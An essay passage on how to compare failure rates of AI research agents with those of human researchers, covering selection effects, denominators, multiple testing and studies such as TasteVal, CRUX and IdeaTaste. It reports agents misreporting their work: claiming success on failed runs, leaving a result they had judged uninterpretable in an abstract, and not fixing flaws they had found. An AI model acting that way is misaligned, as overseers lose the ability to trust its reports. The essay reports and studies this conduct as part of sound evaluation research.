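Karpathy's 20 changes together made a larger model train 11% faster, so they can't all have been luck. gu-log also reports that the improvements added up. But testing all 20 together can't show that each one helped the larger model, since a few strong changes could make up for several useless ones.

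A realistic set of ideas contains some good ones. If 10 of the 700 changes worked and the test detected 80% of them, the agent would keep 8 real improvements and about 17 changes that only appeared to work. The failure rate in its log would be 96%, compared with a true rate of almost 99%, and about two thirds of the changes it kept would not be real improvements.

Autoresearch doesn't use a 2.5% threshold. It compares each new score with the best so far, which makes luck less of a problem than one might expect. If every change is useless and scores differ only by chance, the first change has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the baseline. The second has to beat two earlier scores, so its chance is 1 in 3, and so on. The expected number of false improvements in 700 tests is

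1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6

The same calculation gives about 4 for the run of 83 experiments and 3 for the run of 33. In practice many changes do harm, which would lower these numbers. If the agent instead ran the baseline again before each test and kept any change that beat that result, it would keep about 350 of the 700 useless changes.

Under the best-so-far rule, a lucky score becomes the one to beat. A later change that improves results by less than the earlier luck did will look like a failure. The agent's log can therefore contain both false successes and false failures.

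After hundreds of tests on the same validation text, some of the surviving changes may suit only that text. Repeating a run with a new random seed won't reveal this, but testing the change on fresh text will.

In the example with 10 good ideas, the agent would need to repeat only 25 of the 700 tests to recheck every idea that passed. If the new tests were independent and equally strict, about 6 of the 8 real improvements would pass again, and on average fewer than one of the 17 false ones would.

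Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a small version of this problem. Their highest score, 92.4, came from adding a collision filter to a finished robot controller. They tried five filter settings and chose the best one on the same tests they used to report the score.

### Poor ideas and poor tests

A log may record a failure when the idea was fine but the agent tested it badly. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra had this problem in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, where they tried four machine-learning ideas with a system built from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research by AI agents.

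Four attempts are too few to give a useful failure rate, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The recurring problems in those attempts are more informative. They include problems of judgment, such as weak scientific taste, and problems of execution, such as drifting from the planned method under pressure or losing track of earlier work. If the agent drifts from the method, its result is weak evidence about whether the original idea works.

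Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, looked for such problems in far more runs. Their collection, AutoResearchEval, contains 100 tasks from seven sciences. Eight agents attempted each task, with a limit of four hours. The agents' models ranged from GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. Another AI agent read the code, logs and report from each of the 800 runs and labelled the problems it found.

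This table groups some of the problems by whether they concern the idea, the design of the test or the work itself.

| Kind of problem | Problem | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A hypothesis that no result could realistically contradict | 45% |
| Idea | Stuck in a narrow set of hypotheses | 23% |
| Idea | A plan that needed too much time or computing | 10% |
| Idea | A repeat of known work | 2% |
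| Test design | A check that relied on the agent's own assumptions or a shortcut | 69% |
| Test design | A measure that didn't fit the question | 68% |
| Test design | An experiment that didn't test the hypothesis | 53% |
| Execution | Code that differed from the method described | 72% |
| Execution | Coding errors or unstable calculations | 26% |
| Execution | Giving up too early | 16% |

These percentages are not failure rates for ideas, because the judging agent was instructed to find 25 to 40 problems in each run, and almost any run would look bad under that instruction. Engineering faults made up only 7.9% of the labels Fei and colleagues counted, which suggests that crashes and broken code are a small share of the problems.

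It is less clear that agents are better at choosing ideas than at testing them, because a judge can compare a report with the code behind it but can't easily recognise a better idea that the agent never wrote down. In another 309 runs, the judge flagged narrow hypotheses, but with too little confidence to count. Fei and colleagues are also less confident in labels that depend on judging an agent's reasoning.

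The judge may also have been too strict in labelling measures unsuitable. Each task came from a published paper, but the agents were given only the background and the open question, not the quantity the paper had measured. In one task about technology in small companies, Claude Sonnet 5 measured the gap in adoption between companies of different sizes. The judge marked this as the wrong measure because the original paper had reported prediction errors, but the agent may have answered a different reasonable question.

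In a clearer case, MiniMax-M3 tested a method that uses images to guide a robot's grip. Its images were 64 pixels wide and it trained for 12 passes through the data, while the published study used images about 4,000 pixels wide and 139 passes. The published method succeeded 82% to 91% of the time, but the agent's robot never did. The agent declared the hypothesis false, which would count as a failed idea in a log.

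A badly run test can produce a false success too. One agent reported that a simple way of forecasting a building's energy use beat a neural network by 22.4%, but the network had barely learned anything. The agent wrote in its own review that the result was "uninterpretable", then left the claim at the start of the abstract. In 82.5% of the runs, an agent found a serious flaw in its own work and didn't fix it.

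Some agents did the work properly but spent their effort on the wrong thing. One had six related problems to solve and was far behind on one of them, which lowered its average. It correctly identified that problem, tried once to solve it and failed, then spent the rest of its budget improving its score on a problem where it had already beaten the reference. The agent chose its direction poorly, but a log of separate experiments might record this as a success.

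### Failure rates and newer models

DeepScientist and the system that Trehan and Chopra tested used models from 2025 or earlier, so their failures show little about agents at the end of 2026. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) argue in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a limit found in one model is evidence only about that model on that date.

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, reported five consecutive runs with a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol. The agent wrote 77 candidate questions about social problems, chose one in each run and finished all five papers. Other AI models rated the papers at or near workshop standard but gave them low marks for novelty.

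Five completed papers don't mean that five ideas worked, because the agent had instructions to submit negative results as they were and to drop questions it couldn't study. Fujimura also decided to include the first run after seeing three of the later results. Even without that late decision, five completed papers in five attempts would be compatible with a true rate of unfinished projects as high as about 50%.

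The agent's choice of questions also depended heavily on its instructions. During development, Fujimura changed the one or two sentences that set the research area, and the agent's candidate questions shifted from computer systems to social problems. A failure rate measured with one set of instructions may therefore not apply to the same model with different instructions.

An important discovery can also come with a high failure rate. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe how, in August 2026, a Claude model generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty other agents while working on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The work raised the share of these zeros proved to lie on a particular line from about 42% to more than 66%. Even if 50 of the initial ideas had contributed to the proof, more than 90% would not have.

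## Which denominator makes a fair comparison with agents

Suppose a researcher writes down 100 ideas in a year, pilots 40, runs 10 in full and succeeds with 4. An agent also produces 100 ideas, but it runs all of them in full and succeeds with 6. The researcher's success rate is 4% of the ideas she wrote down, 10% of those she piloted and 40% of those she ran in full. The agent's rate is 6% by all three measures, because it never dropped an idea.

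The agent therefore looks slightly better if one counts ideas noted and far worse if one counts full runs. Her 40% covers only ideas that she had filtered twice, first by choosing which to pilot and then by looking at the pilots' results, whereas the agent's 6% covers unfiltered ideas. Her 4% may understate the quality of her ideas, since some of the 90 she never ran in full might have worked. If three of them would have, her ideas were slightly better than the agent's.

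To match the stages, one could ask the agent to rank its 100 ideas before it runs them, then count the successes among its top 10. If it ranked them at random, its top 10 would contain 0.6 successes on average, compared with her 4. If its top 10 contained 4 of its 6 successes, it would have chosen as well as she did without running any pilots.

The result of the comparison also depends on which resource one counts. Suppose a pilot takes 5 hours on one processor, a full run takes 100, and each hour of processor time costs $2.50. Suppose also that the researcher works 1,000 hours at $100 an hour, while the agent needs 50 hours of supervision at the same rate and $5,000 in language model fees.

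| Denominator | Researcher | Agent | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas noted | 4% succeed | 6% succeed | Agent, by a margin that could be luck |
| Ideas piloted | 10% succeed | 6% succeed, without pilots | Researcher |
| Ideas fully run | 40% succeed | 6% succeed | Researcher |
| Human hours | 250 per success | 8 per success | Agent |
| Processor-hours | 300 per success | 1,667 per success | Researcher |
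| Money | $25,750 per success | $5,833 per success | Agent |

### Ideas, pilots and projects

The number of ideas written down is easy to distort. An agent can write hundreds of ideas in an hour, so its developer can lower its success rate by asking for a longer list. People also differ in which ideas they record. Si and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by having other researchers carry out a fixed set of ideas from each source.

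The number of pilot experiments is harder to inflate, but people and agents divide their work into experiments differently. In *TasteVal*, a person or a model proposes experiments on a set problem, and a separate coding agent runs them. The best expert attempts included about 49 experiments each, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 24. Experts usually changed one thing per experiment, but another model, Claude Fable 5.1, bundled several training runs into a single experiment. A failure rate per experiment would therefore use different units of work for people and agents.

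The software also affects how many training runs an agent does and how often it scores its work. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own code instead of instructing the coding agent, it did about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often. Its results were about equally good either way.

Full projects are closer to what people mean when they ask whether a researcher succeeded. Someone other than the agent has to judge the result, because agents often report success even when they fail. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe an analysis of 849 failed runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, in which 641 ended with a message that the work was complete. A count of projects also has to include the ones that people abandoned.

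### Hours, computing and money

An hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's time, and which one does better can depend on the length of the test. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that agents from 2024 and 2025 did better than experts on AI research tasks when time was short, and worse when it was long. One source of such results is RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems that 61 experts attempted for eight hours at a time. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* that its 32-hour human score is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts. One person working for 32 hours might have scored higher by building on earlier work, or lower by getting stuck.

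Hours of human work are easier to compare if the agent's side includes the time people spend setting up and supervising the agent. Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi (2026), in *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems*, had agents build a search system for a telecoms company's fault reports. The agents' best system put a correct document first for 34% of queries, compared with 38% for the best human-designed system. The agents' project took ten weeks, while the human project took ten months.

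Model fees came to $150 to $200 for a series of 10 to 20 experiments with the agent that found the best system. This excludes the work of preparing the software, which took a lot of trial and error because agents stalled, repeated experiments or left processors idle.

Computing is a sensible denominator when processors are scarcer than researchers. TasteVal measures it with a compute multiplier:

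compute multiplier = C_expert / C_model

C_expert and C_model are the processor-hours that the expert and the model needed to reach the same score, which is the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2.

This measure leaves out the cost of thinking. In one test, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It became about 1.4 times as efficient with processor time, though that gain could be due to chance, and the whole run cost 53% more. An agent can therefore score better on this measure by spending more money on thinking.

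Dollar costs put human and agent work on the same scale, but prices change quickly. An average TasteVal run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including the expert's pay. In early tests, a small software change cut the fees for the model proposing experiments about fivefold without affecting its performance, so a cost per success from last year may be of little use today.

The best denominator depends on the question. Fully testing a random sample of ideas from humans and from agents would show who has better ideas. Giving both the same list of ideas and letting each pick the same number would show who chooses better. A laboratory deciding how to spend its budget would want the cost per success. For the complaint that agents choose research directions badly, the most useful comparison is probably between full human and agent projects that start from the same question with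 similar resources.

### When only successful human work is in the comparison

Kirgis and colleagues came close to that design in what they call shadow evaluations, part of the CRUX project. They gave an agent a central question from each of two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that weren't yet public, and the papers' authors graded the agent's work. One question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate.

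The agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model fees and separate credit for processors. The authors scored its two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The study included only questions that a human team had already turned into a paper, so the human success rate on these two questions was bound to be 100%, at least if success means reaching submission. The human teams also had much more time and used far more processor-hours than the agent.

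Suppose, for illustration, that a good team turns one in three of the projects it starts into a conference submission. Two projects would then both fall short 44% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues also did three other agent runs. Two were pilots, one on each question, with the model's extended reasoning switched off, and they thought the results too poor to send to the authors. The third repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and had similar problems. At the same success rate, five independent runs would all fail 13% of the time, but these runs weren't independent, since they covered only two questions and four used the same model.

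The choice of questions also helped the agent. Researchers can spend weeks on a question before finding that it leads nowhere, but work on these two had already produced results. On the other hand, the agent had to produce a paper even if its project stalled. A person might have dropped the project, and there would have been no paper to reject.

The two sides were also graded differently. The authors knew that an agent had written the papers, and nobody graded the human papers the same way. Conference decisions are partly random too. Kirgis and colleagues note that when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Scores of 1 and 2 are low enough that this randomness probably didn't matter here.

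The human side is even more selected in *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which compares proposals by language models with papers that people published in 2026. Six models searched the literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas, including code generation.

Another model checked whether a proposal matched a paper on five points: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Rarer kinds of agreement counted for more. By this measure, the 2026 papers matched one another on only 11% to 14% of their content, depending on the area. The models' proposals averaged 18% of that level, so they matched about 2% of the papers' content.

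A low match shows that the models proposed research different from what people published, but not that it was worse. Llama 4 Scout, an older model, matched more human ideas than any other model but got the lowest ratings from expert reviewers.

The reviews are better evidence about quality. Eleven reviewers scored 96 proposals and 96 papers without knowing which were which. The papers averaged 71 out of 100 for expected success, and the proposals averaged 50. Proposals that matched no human paper averaged 47, which counts against the idea that they were good directions people had overlooked.

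The papers still had an advantage, because researchers had usually been able to test and revise the ideas before publishing them, while the proposals were untested first versions. Researchers who published in the summer of 2026 could also have read work from earlier that year, which the proposal writers couldn't search. A fairer comparison would use the untested ideas in researchers' notebooks at the end of 2025. These would probably score below 71 too, but nobody knows by how much.

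TasteVal also selects its human results, though less severely. Its 24 experts attempted eight tasks, with at least two experts on each. The human score for each task is the best expert's, while a model's score is its average over six runs. If three experts attempt a task and their scores follow a bell curve, the best score will, on average, be about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean for experts.

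Opus 5.5 still beat this selected group. Its compute multiplier was 2.3 (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), meaning the group needed 2.3 times as much computing to reach the same score. After the full budget, however, its improvement over a deliberately weak starting solution was only 1.14 times as large as the group's. The two measures can differ this much because late gains are often small, so a slightly better score can take many more hours.

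TasteVal supplies the problem and a clear score, so it doesn't test whether a model can find a problem worth solving. When its developers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. No experts worked under the same conditions, so it is unclear whether human performance would have fallen as much.

### When the agent's failures are missing

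Selection can also favour agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train language models out of bad behaviour such as deception. They also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents worked in groups of five for up to two days, saw the score of every method they tried and built on one another's work. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people had suggested ideas.

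The best agent method on a problem came from about 150 attempts, and the best human idea from about four. If every attempt on both sides came from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average and the best of four about 1.0, so the agents would win easily even if their individual ideas were no better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best score exaggerates the agents' result and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

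In another test, which has a more even denominator, they compared 30 new agent runs started from the human ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own starting point. The human ideas didn't lead to better results, which suggests that the agents' own starting points were about as useful, at least on problems with a clear score and plenty of published methods.

The number of attempts can be hard to interpret even when developers report it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues give an example from MLE-bench, which tests agents on 75 past data-science competitions. An agent using an OpenAI model from 2024 earned a medal-level score in 16.9% of single attempts. With eight attempts per competition, it did so at least once in 34.1% of competitions. If each attempt had an independent 16.9% chance of success, the second figure would be 77%. The agent's successes were mostly repeats on the same competitions,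 so extra attempts helped much less than the single-attempt rate would suggest.

Developers can hide an agent's failures most easily when they submit its papers to a conference for blind review. Kirgis and colleagues point out that papers are cheap to generate, so developers can submit many, announce the ones that are accepted and never mention the rest. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

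Some demonstrations give a denominator. The developers of AI Scientist-v2, a system that writes papers from start to finish, submitted three of its papers to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at a leading language-processing conference that year, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. Neither result shows how many more papers the system would have to write for another to succeed.

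An author with ten published papers may have just as many rejected ones that nobody sees. Comparing an agent's accepted paper with a person's is fairer than it appears, because failures are left out on both sides. But it shows only that the agent can succeed, not how often.

### Ordinary failures or poor judgment

One can make a good case from these studies that agents fail at an ordinary rate. Both NeurIPS teams said the CRUX agents' early hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. The teams then had months to find something better, while the agent had six days.

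Human ideas also do badly when people can't revise them. Most of the human ideas that Si and colleagues tested probably failed. In Chen and colleagues' study, a human idea succeeded only if it improved the model's results on every safety test for a problem without damaging its general abilities. On three of the seven problems, no human idea met that standard.

Agents may not be unusual in sticking to familiar methods. In TasteVal, a language model classified the solutions that models and experts submitted. It labelled none of the 540 model solutions it examined, and none of the experts' solutions, as containing a newly invented part. Of the experts' solutions, 72% combined existing methods and 20% only tuned a known recipe. Both the experts and the models might have been more original with more than 40 hours of computing.

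The criticism of the agents is mostly about what they did after an idea failed. The agent working on personality traits planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. It tried the first of three planned methods, saw some encouraging results and ignored the other two. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left but never fundamentally changed course again, and eventually argued that the detector it had been asked to design couldn't exist.

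Other AI systems also reviewed both agents' papers and judged them not good enough. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One used just over a third of its budget for model fees, and the other about 40%.

A high failure rate for ideas doesn't excuse this. If each new approach has a 10% chance of working, six approaches give a 47% chance of at least one success, and fifteen give 79%. A researcher with time and money left should therefore try more approaches when ideas fail more often. Some of the agent's six approaches may not have been bad ideas, since it had tested its early hypotheses on small, artificial datasets.

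One objection to this evidence is that GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days in the repeat experiment, with nearly 100 hours left. The agents' common weakness therefore seems to be planning how to use resources, not reluctance to spend them. A software fault also reset the Opus 4.8 agent 14 times in one run and 5 times in the other, although both runs went wrong in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which could have affected how they read the logs.

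Nobody kept similar logs of the human teams, who may also have stuck with bad approaches for weeks. TasteVal recorded both people and models, so it allows a limited comparison. In the best expert runs, people cancelled about 11% of the experiments they proposed. Opus 5.5 cancelled 7%, Fable 5.1 3% and GPT-6 Astra less than 1%. People seem quicker to abandon a test that is going badly, though bundling several training runs into one experiment also makes the experiment harder for a model to cancel.

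All three models still did about as well as the experts, or better. Failing to abandon a bad test may not matter much when each experiment quickly produces a clear score.

Opus 4.8's results are the most informative because both studies tested it. On TasteVal, its final scores were about the same as the best experts', and its compute multiplier was 0.84. In CRUX, where it also had to decide what counted as a good answer, it wrote two papers that experts rejected. Ordinary failure rates could explain why its first ideas didn't work, but not why it stopped looking for better ones. On this evidence, the criticism of agents' judgment seems right for open-ended questions and much weaker for problems with a reliable score.

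Two questions are too few to show how large the gap is. The gap may also have changed already, because Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier nearly three times that of Opus 4.8. Better performance on problems with a clear score doesn't guarantee better judgment on open-ended ones, but a new shadow evaluation could test whether it helps.

### When a few ideas carry most of the value

A success rate doesn't measure how much each success is worth. Suppose one researcher tries 20 ideas and 10 of them work, each reducing the cost of training a model by 1 unit. Another tries 20 and only one works, but it saves 40 units. The first researcher's success rate is 50% and the second's is 5%, but the second has saved four times as much.

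A better measure is

value per hour = h × v / c

where h is the success rate, v is the average value of a success and c is the number of hours per attempt. One can replace hours with processor-hours or dollars. An agent with a low success rate may still be worth using if its attempts are quick, and a person with a high one may achieve little if all the successes are trivial.

Research ideas may differ enormously in value. Suppose a field has 100 successful ideas, and the second best is worth half as much as the best, the third best a third as much, and so on. The top ten then account for 56% of the total value. An agent that found every idea except those ten would match 90% of the field's successes but produce only 44% of the value. Another agent that found only the best idea would produce 19% of the value with a single success.

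Short records are also unreliable because ideas vary in value. A researcher whose ideas each have a 5% chance of a big success will have none in 20 attempts about 36% of the time. Someone comparing her with an agent over those 20 attempts might wrongly conclude that she can't produce big successes.

Variety matters more when big successes are rare. Suppose two agents each test 100 ideas, and any distinct idea has a 1% chance of being a major discovery. The first agent's ideas are all different, so it has a 63% chance of making at least one discovery. The second tests ten versions each of 10 ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, so its chance is about 10%. Both agents have a 1% success rate on average, but ten versions of one discovery are worth little more than one.

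This may be a disadvantage for agents. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite evidence that agents explore a narrower range of questions than people do, and every set of proposals in IdeaTaste was less varied than the human papers. But variety isn't always useful. Chen and colleagues' agents kept improving their scores while the variety of their methods stayed flat or fell slightly. When a score can guide the search, refining one good method can work better than trying many.

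Reviewers' impressions of an idea can't replace measurements of its value. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues describe a benchmark of seven research competitions in which automatic ratings of a method's novelty had almost no correlation with its performance (−0.06). A novel method that fails can still teach people something, but an idea that sounds original may not be valuable.

### What both sides should report

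Anyone comparing people with agents could avoid most of these problems by keeping the same kind of record for both.

| What to report | For people | For agents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Who chose the question, and what the team had already tried | The same, plus all instructions and hints |
| Success threshold | Set before the first full test | The same threshold |
| Ideas at each stage | How many the team noted, piloted, fully ran, dropped and left unfinished | The same, plus the agent's ranking of its ideas before testing |
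| Attempts | Every person or team that started, including those who gave up | Every run, including pilots and crashes |
| Selection | Average result and best result | The same, with the best taken from the same number of attempts |
| Resources | Working hours, pay and computing | Computing, model fees, and human hours for set-up and supervision |
| Value | The size of each success, and whether it held up in a repeat test | The same |

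The agent's ranking takes almost no effort to collect and lets us compare its choices with the humans' choices, as in the example at the start. The rule about selection deals with comparisons such as the best of 150 attempts against the best of four. With a full record, we can draw four of the agent's attempts at random, take the best, and repeat this many times to see how well it would typically do with four. If later attempts built on earlier ones, using the first four is better, because an agent with only four attempts couldn't have learned from the rest.

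Judges should not know which side produced the results they are judging. Removing names isn't enough to ensure this, since IdeaTaste's reviewers correctly labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated. They also mistook 39% of the human papers for AI work, so a judge's guess about the source can affect either side's score. Asking judges to record their guesses would at least let researchers check for this effect.

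The records should include code and logs as well as a final report. According to research that Fujimura cites, logs and code are far more effective than the final paper alone for detecting problems such as choosing results after the fact. Agents produce such logs automatically, but people usually don't. A shared system like Marin's, where a change has to pass the same test whoever proposes it, would give people and agents similar records with little extra work.

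A fair comparison also needs many attempts. By the rule of thumb that companies use to plan A/B tests, reliably distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 20% one takes about 200 attempts each by agents and people. That is practical for small training changes, but not for six-day projects that experts have to grade by hand. For large projects, researchers will have to pool results from many laboratories. Until then, logs of what an agent or a person did after a failure will probably be more informative than the success rate.
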